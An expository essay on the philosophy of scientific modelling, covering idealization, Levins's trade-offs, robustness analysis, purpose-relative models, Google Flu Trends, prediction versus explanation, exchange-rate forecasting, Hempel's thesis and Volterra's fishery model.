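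Norton thinks physicists can do without the infinite system. He gives the example of the curves

f(x) = (x/L)^(2n)

where L is a fixed distance and n is a whole number. Every one of these curves is smooth. But when n is 50, the curve's height is about 0.00003 at x = 0.9L and about 14,000 at x = 1.1L, so it already looks like a floor with a vertical wall. If n is as large as the number of molecules in a kettle, nobody could measure the difference. In the same way, the properties of boiling water change smoothly but so fast that the change looks like a jump. Norton adds that if real water did make a perfectly sudden jump, this would refute the theory that water is made of finitely many molecules.

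He also points out that infinite systems can behave strangely. An infinite row of weights joined by springs can start moving by itself, which violates the conservation of energy. A physicist who took such a system seriously as a stand-in for a crystal would first have to add conditions to rule this out, and she would choose them by looking at how finite crystals behave.

Norton's argument seems right about phase transitions. It turns an idealization into an approximation by removing the infinite body of water but keeping the mathematical limit. Physicists still need the limit because the exact smooth function is too complicated to use. The argument doesn't settle Rice's broader claim that some models are distorted throughout, with no accurate part that a scientist could separate from the rest.

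### Generality, realism and precision

If all models have to distort something, modellers can at least choose what. Levins wrote in 1966 that biologists would like their models to be as general, as realistic and as precise as possible, and that they can't have all three. He described three strategies that biologists were using:

| What they gave up | What they did | Who did it |
| --- | --- | --- |
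| Generality | Measured what matters for one species over a short time and calculated numerical predictions | Many fishery biologists |
| Realism | Wrote general equations, such as Volterra's, and derived exact results | Most physicists who moved into population biology |
| Precision | Used graphs and assumptions like "this rises as that falls", and predicted only which of two quantities would be larger | Levins and Robert MacArthur |

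He did not formally define the three terms in that paper. Judging from his examples, generality is the range of situations a model covers, realism is how well its assumptions match what happens in nature, and precision is how exact its results are. The physicists hoped that their unrealistic assumptions would cancel out, and that small departures from reality would cause only small errors. The second hope is close to Laymon's condition, and it fails in the grass example.

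Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population*, replied that there is no necessary trade-off. They defined a more general model as one that applies to more real systems, a more realistic model as one that takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect, and a precise model as one that gives point predictions. Then they compared two equations for the growth of a population of size N:

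N' = rN

N' = rN + αN²

Here r is the growth rate, and α is the effect of crowding, which is normally negative. The second equation is more general because it covers crowded populations as well as every population the first one covers, since α can be zero. It is also more realistic, because it includes one more factor, and it is just as precise, because it gives equally exact predictions once someone fills in the numbers.

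Levins had two main answers. First, he had said that nobody can maximize all three qualities at once, which still allows a model to improve in all three. If every possible model is a point on a graph, with generality on one axis and realism on the other, a bad model near the origin can easily improve in both ways. A model at the outer edge can become more realistic only by becoming less general, unless the region of possible models happens to be a rectangle, with a single best model at its far corner. Levins also asked why anyone would stop adding terms to a model if extra terms always improved it in every way.

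His second answer was that zero is a special value in biology. A population with α = 0 grows forever, but with even a tiny negative α it eventually levels off. A biologist who includes crowding also has to look for it, measure it and perhaps control it in an experiment. A model that covers every population by including dozens of factors, most of them set to zero, is only formally general.

Levins also thought Orzack and Sober's definition of realism was too narrow, because a model's realism depends on the question being asked. The founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, although they knew real environments change. They were asking whether weak natural selection could produce evolution at all, and the assumption did no harm for that question. It became unrealistic when biologists began to ask how populations respond to a changing environment.

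The first answer is correct, but it leaves a rather weak claim, which Levins said had seemed obvious to him to the point of triviality. Jay Odenbaugh, in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2003, online 2022), attributes the trade-off to the practice of model building. He argues that it arises because biological systems are complex and people have limited abilities, so Orzack and Sober's argument about the formal properties of equations misses the point. Weisberg also defends Levins in *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), reading the 1966 paper as mainly a justification for using multiple idealized models.

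John Matthewson and Weisberg argued in 2009 that some trade-offs are more than practical. They distinguished several kinds and looked closely at the one between precision and generality. Suppose the foxes on different islands have different death rates. A model that puts the death rate at exactly 0.5 fits fewer islands than one that puts it between 0.3 and 0.7, and better computers won't change that. This limit seems real, though it covers only part of what Levins claimed. In *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, Rice uses three case studies to argue that another trade-off isn't a strict theoretical limit, and that the best way to handle it depends heavily on context.

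### Robustness analysis

A result may come from what a model gets right or from what it distorts. Levins suggested studying the same problem with several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If they all lead to a similar result, it is what he called a "robust theorem", which is less likely to come from the distortions in any one model.

His example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. One of his models had two separate habitats and another had a continuous range of them. Both ignored genetics, so a third model included a gene with two variants. All three supported the claim.

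The standard example in philosophy is the Volterra principle, which holds that a poison that kills both predators and prey will leave more prey and fewer predators. Suppose a poison adds 0.1 to the yearly death rates of both the rabbits and the foxes. In the original model, fox births now equal deaths when 0.02x = 0.6, so the balance rises from 25 rabbits to 30, and the number of foxes falls from 10 to 9. The table gives the same calculation for two variations. In the first, there is only enough grass for 100 rabbits. In the second, grass is unlimited but the foxes fight, which adds 0.2y to their death rate.

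| Model | Balance without poison | Balance with poison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 25 rabbits, 10 foxes | 30 rabbits, 9 foxes |
| Limited grass | 25 rabbits, 7.5 foxes | 30 rabbits, 6 foxes |
| Fighting foxes | 125 rabbits, 10 foxes | 120 rabbits, 9 foxes |

The principle still holds after the change to the grass, but it fails when the foxes fight. With fewer foxes there are fewer fights, and this saves more foxes than the poison kills, so the foxes can get by on fewer rabbits.

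*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) sets out the four steps of robustness analysis as Weisberg describes it. The modeller first checks whether a group of models share a result, then finds the assumption they have in common. Next, she states a theorem that connects the assumption to the result, "other things being equal". Finally, she looks for conditions that break the connection, as the fighting does here.

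Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni argued in 2010 that it isn't always a problem if a model's result changes when its assumptions do. Ignoring fights means assuming that a real cause is absent, so if including them changes the result, we have learned that fighting may matter. It is worse if the result depends on an assumption that the modeller made only to keep the mathematics manageable, such as the exact formula for how many rabbits a fox catches, because the result may then be an artefact of that assumption.

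Levins recognized that two models can agree because they share a feature that may be unrealistic. His example was the claim that species with a high growth rate have smaller populations on average. He wrote that this follows from the standard equation for growth up to a limit K, and Leigh had derived it from a quite different model without a limit. But in both models, a high growth rate also makes a population crash faster when it is too large. This effect was unintended and may not occur in real animals. Adding a term for outside predators can even reverse the result. Levins called the theorem "fragile" and compared relying on it to looking at a map under a microscope.

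Orzack and Sober raise a more basic objection to robustness analysis. If we know that one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is also true. But if every model is false, or if we don't know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing. Bycroft (2010) reports in *Going Outside the Model* that they concluded the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

Levins answered that models aren't simply true or false. They share a core C, which may be true, and each adds a part V, which varies between models and is there for convenience. If C gives the result R when combined with each admissible V, then R follows from C alone. Nobody can try every V in practice, but getting R with a wide range of them gives some reason to think that C is responsible. On this account, modellers can use robustness analysis to identify which assumption to test, but they still need observations to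 show that C is true of the animals.

Some philosophers want more than this, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if so many different models agreed on something false. Harris thinks this intuition comes from a misleading comparison with measurement. If she weighs herself on several scales from different manufacturers and they all read 300 pounds, she should believe them, because her weight causes all the readings and the scales are unlikely to share the same fault. The number of rabbits on an island doesn't cause a model's output in this way, so the truth of a result wouldn't by itself explain why several models with different false assumptions agree on it. The argument fails even for scales if one factory made them all with the same faulty spring.

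Models often share assumptions because modellers read the same textbooks and use the same mathematics. The original model and the one with limited grass predict the same effect from the poison, but both assume that foxes never fight. Even if an ecologist built ten more models with that assumption, their agreement would not make the prediction more reliable if the assumption were false. To find out whether the poison will leave more rabbits on her island, she needs to know how the foxes there die.

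## For whom, for how long and for what a model holds

An ecologist's equations might work well on her island this year but be useless to her successor in ten years, or to a vet who has to treat one sick fox. Stachowiak included such limits in his third feature of models, pragmatic restriction, which ties a model to certain users, periods and operations. In the passage that Podnieks translates, the operations may be mental, like solving an equation, or physical, like towing a hull, and the users may be human or artificial. Stachowiak later expressed this as a formula, Mod(M, O, U, t, P), which can be read as "M is a model of the original O for the user U during the time t for the purpose P". On this account, the question "Is this a good model of the island?" is incomplete unless we specify the user, the time and the purpose.

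Philosophers writing in English reached a similar position decades later. In *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, Giere (2004) proposed the formula "S uses X to represent W for purposes P", where S is a scientist, a group or a whole scientific community, X is often a model, and W is an aspect of the real world. *The Cybernetic "General Model Theory"* (2018) credits Stachowiak with anticipating recent philosophy of science, although his theory never gave the sciences a shared concept of a model.

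Giere's W has to be real, while Stachowiak's original can be a ship nobody has built. Giere's formula also has no term for time. We could put a date into the target instead, so that the ecologist's model represents "the island in 2026" rather than "the island". This works logically, but a separate term for time is useful because people tend to go on using a model under the same name after its target has changed.

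### Users

Giere (2002), in *How Models Are Used To Represent Physical Reality*, takes an ordinary road map as the prototype of a model. Transit maps show more clearly how much a model depends on its user. SoSy-Lab's lecture slides *Modelle und Grundlagen der Modellierung* (2019) use the map of Munich's urban railways as an example. The map is for passengers, and it shows them where the lines go and where they can change trains. It leaves out the trains, the travel times and where the carriages stand when not in use. It also shows two underground lines south of the centre with kinks that don't match their real course.

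The map's distortions don't matter to a passenger, who only needs to know which line to take and where to get off. A track engineer planning repairs needs the lengths, slopes and curves of the track, which the map doesn't show. If she took a kink on the map for a real bend, she might impose a speed limit on straight track. The same map can therefore stand in for the railway for the passenger but not for her.

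Users also differ in what they already know. The passenger can use the map safely because he has learned that its angles mean nothing. The philosopher Boon argues that in research, too, the perspective of a discipline is crucial to how models provide knowledge.

### Operations and purposes

A model can also work for one task and fail for another with the same user. On the London Underground map, Leicester Square and Covent Garden look about as far apart as many other neighbouring stations, but they are less than 300 metres apart. A tourist who uses the map to find a route between them will get there, but if she uses it to decide whether to walk, she may pay for a train ride that takes longer than the walk.

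Knuuttila (2010) describes models as tools in this sense. They are concrete things whose design makes certain scientific questions easier to study, and people learn by building and manipulating them. The shipbuilder's small hull is designed for towing. He can't use it to find out whether the real ship's plates would buckle in a storm, because nobody designed the hull's strength to match the ship's.

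A model's purpose determines which operations matter, and so what the modeller should include. A forester who wants to know how much timber a wood will yield can multiply the number of trunks by their average volume. If one hectare has 400 young spruces of 0.5 m³ each and another has 80 old trees of mixed species of 2.5 m³ each, her model correctly gives 200 m³ for both. A biologist studying biodiversity would find the two hectares very different, because the old trees have holes where birds nest and dead branches where beetles live. Even a dead tree, which adds nothing to the timber total, might be one of the most valuable things in the wood in a biodiversity model.

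More accurate measurements of the trunks would not help the biologist. The timber model might still be good enough for some question about wildlife, but she would have to check that separately, because its success with timber is not evidence that it works for wildlife.

In Giere's example, an engineer who studies how water flows through a pipe treats the water as a continuous fluid. This works because even a pipe one centimetre wide is about 30 million molecules across. A physicist who studies Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny grains in water, has to treat the water as separate molecules, because the grains move when more molecules happen to hit them on one side than on the other. The two models contradict each other if both are meant as complete descriptions of water, but using each for its own problem creates no conflict.

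### A model that went out of date

Google Flu Trends is a well-known case of a model that failed over time. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but one to two weeks late. Google could produce an estimate in about a day by counting searches.

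Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2009. They took 50 million common search queries, tested how well each one tracked the CDC's figures, and kept the best 45. Then they fitted the equation

logit(P) = b₀ + b₁ logit(Q)

where P is the fraction of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the fraction of searches that use one of the 45 queries, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). They calibrated the parameters b₀ and b₁ on past data. When P and Q are small and b₁ is close to 1, the equation says roughly that twice as many flu searches mean twice as many flu patients.

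At first this worked very well. On data from 2007–08 that the engineers had not used for fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). But the model underestimated the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, in spring, and Google revised it. Then it began to overestimate. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that it had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13, some of its estimates were about double the CDC's figures. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

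Lazer and colleagues suggested that changes to Google's own search engine were part of the cause. In 2011 Google began recommending related searches to its users, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could lead to more flu searches without any more flu. If b₁ is 1 and a change of this kind makes people search for flu 50% more often, the estimate also rises by about 50%, even if the number of patients stays the same. The mapping from searches to patients depended on how people searched when the engineers calibrated it. (In other cases the model itself changes its target, as when a forecast of a petrol shortage sends drivers to fill their tanks.)

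Age was only one of the model's problems. With 50 million queries to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, some queries were bound to fit by accident. The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, whose season, like flu's, is in winter. Lazer and colleagues called the first version partly a winter detector, which would explain why it missed a pandemic in spring. A model like that is wrong from the start, but nobody can tell until flu and winter stop coinciding. Since Google never published the 45 queries, outsiders couldn't work out how much of the later error came from the model's age and how much from accidental matches.

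### Models of and models for

The German computer scientist Bernd Mahr gave the user an even larger role. His *Cargo* holds that a thing becomes a model when someone conceives of it as one, and that a model's basic function is to carry something, which he calls its cargo. In a later essay, *Modelle und ihre Befragbarkeit*, he wrote that a model is always both *of* something and *for* something. People load the cargo when they make the model from one thing, and unload it when they apply the model to another.

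SoSy-Lab's slides describe a model used in software development as having two originals, the part of the world where people will use the software and the software itself. Suppose an analyst studies a bank and draws a diagram with a box for "customer", a box for "account" and a line between them meaning "owns". The diagram is a model of the bank. Programmers then write a program that follows it, so the diagram is also a model for the program.

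The two relations differ in what has to be corrected when there is a mismatch. The diagram is wrong if it gives every account a single owner but the bank allows joint accounts, and the program is wrong if it doesn't allow joint accounts but the diagram does. Programmers can follow a bad diagram perfectly and produce software that the bank can't use, so checking the program against the diagram doesn't replace checking the diagram against the bank.

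Mahr's claim that every model is both a model of something and a model for something seems true if "for" covers both doing or making something and finding something out, but then it means little more than that people use models for purposes. Giere mentions a planned trip to the supermarket, shopping list included, as a model that may never apply to anything if an emergency keeps the shopper at home. It is plainly a model for a trip, but calling it a model of a trip as well requires Stachowiak's broad notion of an original. An astronomer's model of a distant galaxy isn't for building anything, and is "for" something only in the weaker sense that the astronomer wants to find something out.

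Frank (2015), in *Modelle und die Hoffnung auf eine bessere Welt*, mostly agrees with Mahr but also concludes that truth isn't a sufficient standard for a model that is partly a plan for a possible world, because there are no facts yet to compare it with. Frank thinks designers should justify such models through open discussion and present them modestly, as an offer to the people who will have to live with the result.

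### "All models are wrong"

In *Science and Statistics* (1976), the British statistician George Box made the best-known remark about the usefulness of models, that all models are wrong. He concluded that scientists can't reach a correct model by adding detail, so they should look for an economical one. He also advised them not to worry about a model's minor errors when it has serious ones.

Some false assumptions in a model matter much more than others. The standard formula for the uncertainty of an average assumes that measurement errors follow a symmetrical bell curve and are independent of each other. If the curve is slightly lopsided, this rarely matters much in a large sample. But if each error tends to resemble the one before, with a correlation of 0.4 that fades steadily over later measurements, the true uncertainty is about √(1.4/0.6) = 1.5 times what the formula gives, and collecting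 more data of the same kind doesn't remove the discrepancy.

The full phrase, "All models are wrong but some are useful", is a section heading in Box's *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979). His example is the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and its form reflects a physical picture of how molecules behave. Box concluded that we need only ask whether such a model is illuminating and useful, not whether it is true.

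Box's advice about tigers was to look for the errors that matter, though people sometimes quote him as if he had said that errors don't matter. For carbon dioxide at 40°C and ordinary atmospheric pressure, the gas law gives the volume to within about half a percent. At 100 times that pressure, it gives nearly four times the true volume. An engineer who used it to design a high-pressure tank could make a dangerous mistake, and the fact that all models are wrong would not excuse it.

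### Does a purpose excuse any model?

If a model only has to be good enough for its purpose, its maker can excuse any failure by saying the model was meant for something else. A more general worry is that standards that depend on users and purposes are arbitrary, so that a model would be good whenever its users liked it.

Podnieks reports that the computer scientist Jeff Rothenberg gave bloodletting as an example of a practice based on an inappropriate model. The medieval doctors who bled their patients were satisfied with their model of the body, which they could use to decide what to do in every case. They chose the model's purpose, which was to cure people, but bleeding generally did not make patients better, and the doctors' satisfaction could not change that.

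Giere likewise argues that scientists choose which similarities between a model and its target to focus on, but that this choice doesn't make their claims about the world less objective. For example, the angles in Watson's model of DNA were not exactly right, but they were close enough to show that the molecule is a double helix. A chemist who needed the exact angles would have had to reject the same model, and both judgements could be correct.

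Stachowiak also held that people can know things only through models, and that nobody can judge models from a standpoint independent of all users and purposes. The East German philosopher Georg Klaus had argued that a series of ever better models would converge on what the object really is. Stachowiak asked in reply how adding up many relative truths could produce an absolute one. But his three restrictions don't depend on this view. Someone can accept that every model has limited uses and also think, like Giere, that some models get closer to the facts than others. Giere prefers the molecular model of water because molecules could in principle explain why the continuous model works, whereas a continuous fluid can't explain Brownian motion.

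In practice, a modeller can answer the objection by stating the model's purpose in advance, which makes it possible for the model to fail. Google's engineers had said that theirs was meant to estimate the current level of flu sooner than the CDC could. Lazer and colleagues found that its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from the CDC's earlier figures. The model failed at its stated purpose, since anyone with those earlier figures could make a better estimate without it.

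They also found that combining the search data with the CDC's figures reduced the error to 0.23, so the search data were a useful supplement to those figures even though they were a poor replacement. Using the data as a supplement is a different purpose, and it had to be tested separately. The philosopher Wendy Parker has developed this way of judging models into an account of "adequacy for purpose".

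A stated purpose helps only if it is specific enough. If Google had promised only "insight into flu", nobody could have shown that its model failed. A health department that opens extra clinics when 4% of visits are for flu would need to know how large the weekly error could be, and how long after calibration that limit would hold. A journalist who only wants to report whether flu is rising or falling could accept much larger errors, as long as they stayed roughly the same from week to week.

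## Prediction and explanation as separate uses

Modellers often claim that a model predicts or explains something. Predicting means anticipating well-defined data that the modeller doesn't yet know, reliably and accurately enough to be useful. Explaining means showing why something happens by tracing it to causes or mechanisms that the model represents. A model can do either without the other, although people tend to treat success at one as a sign of success at the other.

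### What counts as a prediction

Scientists often say that a model "predicts" whatever it outputs. In this weak sense, the Lotka–Volterra equations predict 25 rabbits even if nobody ever counts them. A prediction in the full sense has to be right about something the modeller didn't know.

A model used for prediction also has to be reliable, so that users know under what conditions they can depend on it. The forecaster Nate Silver correctly predicted the winner in all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election. But most of those states were never in doubt, and polling errors tend to go the same way in similar states, so his result was much weaker evidence than 50 independent successes would have been. It takes several elections to show that a method like his is reliable.

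No model predicts everything about its target, so a forecaster has to state which aspects she is predicting in a way that others can check. A prediction can be a number, a pattern, or a claim that something won't happen. It can also be about something that already exists but hasn't been discovered. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune within about one degree of that position.

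The requirement that the data be unknown is the easiest to break by accident. Modellers often split old data into two parts, calibrate the model on the first part and compare its output with the second, "held-back" part. This is a much better test than checking the fit to the first part. But if the model fails, and the modeller revises and retests it on the same data, the held-back data have started to shape the model. Suppose she tries 20 useless versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If she publishes only that version, readers will see a model that succeeded on data she never used for calibration.

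The same thing can happen when 20 honest teams each test one model and only the lucky team publishes. A modeller can avoid her own part of the problem by asking someone else to keep the held-back data or by waiting for new data.

Many researchers don't test their predictions. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, describes a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals. Only 52 were empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of those properly built or tested a predictive model.

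### Forecasting exchange rates

By the early 1980s, economists had several models of exchange rates that fitted past data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested how well three of them could forecast. The simplest, the Frenkel–Bilson model, has the form

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(r − r\*)

where s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, m and y are the logarithms of the American money supply and real income, r is the short-term interest rate, and the stars mark the same quantities abroad. The Dornbusch–Frankel model adds expected inflation, and the Hooper–Morton model adds trade balances as well.

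The data began in March 1973, when the major currencies started to float. Meese and Rogoff estimated each model's parameters on the data through November 1976 and forecast exchange rates up to twelve months ahead. They then added December's data, estimated the parameters again and made new forecasts, and repeated this each month through June 1981. They compared the results with those of a "random walk" model, which forecasts that the exchange rate will stay at its current level.

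In their main comparison, none of the three models had a smaller typical error than the random walk at any horizon. (Typical error here means the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error.) Meese and Rogoff suspected that unstable demand for money in the United States might be the cause, so they also tried replacing the money supplies with price levels. The table gives that version's typical errors for twelve-month forecasts, as approximate percentages.

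| Exchange rate | Random walk | Frenkel–Bilson | Dornbusch–Frankel | Hooper–Morton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dollar/mark | 13.0 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.3 | 21.8 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Dollar/pound | 10.0 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 14.8 |
| Dollar/average of ten currencies | 8.7 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The random walk's forecasts were also poor, with an error of 18% for the yen, but those of the economic models were worse. A few variants were more accurate than the random walk in particular cases, but none was consistently so. For the yen against the mark, the Dornbusch–Frankel model had a twelve-month error of 16.0%, compared with 19.4% for the random walk.

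This study is evidence that a good fit to known data doesn't guarantee good forecasts. According to the paper, earlier support for the forecasting models came from how well they fitted the data used to estimate them, so the study doesn't show that earlier economists had misused held-back data. The paper also doesn't contain the count people sometimes cite it for, that 37 out of 40 published models failed on new data.

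Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual future values of their inputs, such as the next year's interest rates. This answers the defence that the models explain exchange rates correctly and forecast badly only because nobody can forecast their inputs. It also means that the test wasn't a prediction in the strict sense. Meese and Rogoff already knew the exchange rates, too, and they tried many variants. But each of these departures made it easier for the models to succeed, so their failure is still informative, although a success would have proved little.

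Another defence is that the models are right but a few years of data are not enough to estimate their parameters. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff took most of the parameters from theory and earlier research, so they had much less to estimate. The models still failed to beat the random walk at horizons under twelve months, so poor estimates were probably not the main problem. Meese and Rogoff also considered whether the oil shocks of the 1970s had changed the true parameters, but reached no definite conclusion. In a later study, *Was it Real?*, the models did "somewhat less badly" on data from the Reagan years.

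### How a false model can predict better than a true one

Although the second defence probably doesn't save the exchange-rate models, it can be correct. Shmueli shows why with a standard formula for the expected squared error of a forecast:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Prediction error has three sources: noise, bias and estimation variance. Noise is the variation that would remain even if we knew the true model exactly. Bias is the error from using a model of the wrong form. Estimation variance arises because we calibrate the model on a limited sample, and another sample would have given different parameter values. Someone who wants to explain the data tries to make the bias small, while someone who wants to predict tries to make the total error small and may accept some bias in exchange for a larger drop in variance.

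Suppose the wheat yield Y of a field depends on rain, x₁, and very slightly on a mineral in the soil, x₂:

Y = x₁ + 0.1x₂ + noise

To keep the numbers simple, we measure everything as a difference from its average, choose units so that rain, mineral and noise each have variance 1, and assume that rain and mineral are uncorrelated. An agronomist knows that both matter, but she has to estimate their coefficients (1 and 0.1) from 20 fields.

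Estimating a coefficient from n fields adds about 1/n to the expected squared error, which is 0.05 here. With both coefficients, the total is about 1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.10. If she leaves out the mineral, her forecasts are off by 0.1x₂, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 on average, but she has only one coefficient to estimate. The total is then about 1 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 1.06, so she makes better forecasts with a model she knows is false.

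This changes as she collects more data, because the cost of estimating the mineral's effect shrinks and the cost of ignoring it doesn't:

| Number of fields | Cost of estimating the mineral's effect | Cost of leaving it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The two models predict about equally well with 100 fields, and the true one predicts better with more. Leaving out a variable generally improves prediction when the data are noisy, the sample is small, or the variable has a small effect or varies little. It also helps when the variable is strongly correlated with the remaining ones, because their effects then can't be told apart in the data. The random walk is an extreme case of this strategy, since it has no parameters to estimate.

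Small improvements like the one from 1.10 to 1.06 add up when a model contains many small effects. But if the farmer wants to know whether adding the mineral would raise his yield, he can't find out from the model without it, and he would be wrong to conclude from its absence that adding it wouldn't help.

The two purposes can also require different variables. Shmueli describes a study in which researchers looked for the causes of the final price in 461 eBay coin auctions. They left out the number of bids because it depends on things like the opening price and the seller's reputation. But someone forecasting the final price halfway through an auction should use the number of bids so far.

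She concludes that predictive and explanatory power are separate dimensions, and that researchers should report how their models do on both. Ptolemy's astronomy has low explanatory power but fairly high predictive power, and sailors navigated by it long after astronomers had rejected its account of the planets. A purely predictive model can still help researchers look for an explanation. If it forecasts much better than the best explanatory model, the explanatory model probably leaves out something in the data.

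### Hempel's thesis

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction share one logical form. One example in their paper *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. The mercury then rises because it warms up too and expands more than the glass.

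We can write this as an argument. Some premises describe the particular situation, such as the mercury in the glass tube and the hot water outside. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The conclusion, that the mercury first drops and then rises, follows logically from these premises. Hempel and Oppenheim require the premises to be testable and true, and to include at least one law without which the conclusion would not follow.

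The same argument is an explanation if we find its premises after seeing the mercury drop, and a prediction if we start with the premises and work out what will happen. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore held that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless someone who knew its premises in time could have used it to predict the event.

Their thesis is that every adequate explanation could have been a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The second claim has well-known counterexamples. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because low air pressure causes both. Hempel could reply that "a storm follows whenever the barometer falls" isn't a genuine law, since it fails if the barometer is broken.

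The flagpole is harder for him to deal with. If a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, then

h = s tan θ

When the sun is 45° above the horizon, a 10 m pole casts a 10 m shadow. Using the same laws about light, we can calculate either the shadow's length from the pole's height or the reverse. Both calculations work as predictions, but only the first explains anything, because the shadow doesn't cause the pole's height. This report's definition of explanation refers to causes because the logical form of a calculation doesn't distinguish causes from effects.

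The first claim is more controversial. Epstein (2008) gives three examples against it in *Why Model?*. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, but nobody can use it to predict when and where the next one will strike. Electrostatics explains lightning, but we can't use it to predict where the next bolt will land. Evolution explains how species arise, but biologists can't predict next year's flu strain. Michael Scriven, an early critic of Hempel, added the case of paresis, a form of brain damage that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis. But most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, so a doctor who knew only about the syphilis should have predicted that the patient would not develop it.

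Hempel and Oppenheim held that the explanation in such cases is incomplete. Their example is a car that overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed. Most cars with a burst tyre don't overturn, so nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. Perhaps we could have predicted it if we had also known the exact speed, the state of the road and how the driver steered. On this view, Scriven's doctor has only part of an explanation.

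This answer is consistent, but it makes almost every explanation outside physics incomplete, and it doesn't help someone decide whether to use a model for forecasting. A geologist trying to forecast next year's earthquakes doesn't have the missing premises. Epstein's examples are also weaker than they seem, because the theories in them do support other predictions. Evolutionary theory lets doctors predict that heavy use of an antibiotic will tend to produce resistant bacteria, although not which patient will have them first. In the 1960s, Hempel still defended the first claim but left the second open.

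### Volterra and the wartime catches

Fishing in the Adriatic fell sharply during the First World War. The Italian zoologist Umberto D'Ancona noticed from market records that sharks, rays and other predators made up a larger share of the catch in those years. At the port of Fiume, their share rose from about 12% in 1914 to over 20% in 1915. D'Ancona asked the mathematician Vito Volterra why less fishing should favour the predators.

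We can get Volterra's answer from the equations for rabbits and foxes. Let x now stand for prey fish and y for predators, both in thousands of tonnes, and suppose that fishing removes both at a yearly rate of 0.2. The equations become

x' = x(1 − 0.1y − 0.2) = x(0.8 − 0.1y)

y' = y(0.02x − 0.5 − 0.2) = y(0.02x − 0.7)

With fishing, the populations balance at x = 0.7/0.02 = 35 for prey and y = 0.8/0.1 = 8 for predators. Without fishing, they balance at 25 and 10. So predators make up 8/43 = 19% of the fish with fishing and 10/35 = 29% without it. The boats take the same fraction of both kinds, so the catch has the same proportion of predators as the sea.

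Fishing changes the balance between predators and prey in two ways. It uses up part of the prey's growth, so what remains can support fewer predators. It also shortens the predators' lives, so each has to eat more to replace itself, which requires more prey. When fishing stops, both effects reverse. This is the Volterra principle from the poison example, with fishing in place of poison.

Real populations may cycle without settling at the balance point, but Volterra showed that the result also holds for averages. Dividing the first equation by x gives x'/x = 0.8 − 0.1y, where the left side is the rate of change of the logarithm of x. Over a full cycle, x returns to its starting value, so this rate averages zero and the average of y is exactly 8. The same reasoning with the second equation gives an average of 35 for x.

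But the war lasted only about four years, and small cycles in this model take about nine. We can instead start with 35 units of prey and 8 of predators, stop the fishing and follow the equations for four years. The predators' share rises every year and reaches about 42%, with 17 units of prey and 12 of predators. We shouldn't take the 42% seriously, because the parameters are made up, but the share moves in the direction that D'Ancona found.

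Volterra knew about the catches before he had the model, so the model explained them rather than predicted them. His principle can also be used to predict that an insect pest should come back in larger numbers after growers spray it with a poison that also kills its natural enemies. This happened to some Californian citrus growers who used DDT in the 1940s.

### How false models can explain

The equations are wrong about fish in many of the same ways that they are wrong about rabbits and foxes. Hempel and Oppenheim required the premises of an explanation to be true, so by their standard Volterra explained nothing. Most philosophers who write about models want to allow that false models like his can explain, but they disagree about how.

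Michael Strevens answers that a model's falsehoods are harmless if they concern only things that make no difference to the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates his test for such things with a window broken by a rock. We start with everything that physically influenced the event, then remove each detail or replace it with a vaguer one, as long as the rest still implies that the window broke. We can remove the rock's exact shape, for example, because it affected how the window broke but not whether it did.

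We can do the same with the fish. The argument about how fishing changes the balance depends on only two facts about feeding, that more predators eat more prey and that more prey feed more predators. It doesn't use the parameter values, or even the exact form of the term xy.

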